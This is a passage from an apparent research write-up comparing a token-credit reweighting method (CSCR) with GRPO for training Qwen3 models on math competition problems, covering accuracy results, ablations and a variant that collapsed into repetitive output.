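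After 300 training steps, the averages over five competition tests, with 32 attempts per problem, were:

| Model | Untrained (%) | GRPO (%) | CSCR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7 | 49.0 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.6 | 71.2 | 73.3 |

These gains are large for such a small change in credit. Raising the weights of sensitive tokens by up to 20% also improved on GRPO, though less than lowering them did, so part of the gain may not depend on which tokens lose credit. A run with random weights of the same size would test this.

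CSCR's weights depend on the sampled token and, because of the division by the average, on the rest of the solution. Words such as "Wait" get less weight than equally good alternatives, so CSCR should discourage hesitation in solutions that are going better than the baseline and encourage it in those going worse. This may be useful, but it comes from the weights, not from evidence about whether hesitating helped. In the experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, solutions grew from about 10,000 to 11,500 tokens under CSCR and stayed between 9,500 and 10,000 under GRPO. He, Wu and Wang did not report whether hesitation words became more common.

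When the maximum reduction was 50% or 100% instead of 20%, the reward fell to nearly zero and solutions shrank to about 6,000 and 2,000 tokens, respectively. Raising the credit of sensitive tokens by up to 50% or 100% made the policy's choices much more random, with little gain in accuracy.

The worst results came from letting the policy's probabilities decide the direction of the update. In this variant, the program added the correct answer to the prompt and recomputed each token's probability. Training then reinforced tokens whose probability rose by more than a threshold and discouraged those whose probability fell by more than a threshold, whether or not the solution was correct. This reversed the sign of the credit for only 1.5% to 5% of tokens. Within about 30 updates, the reward fell from roughly 0.8 to zero, and the model filled its 20,480-token limit with repetitions of words such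 as "the" and "but". These were among the words whose probability the added text had most often raised.
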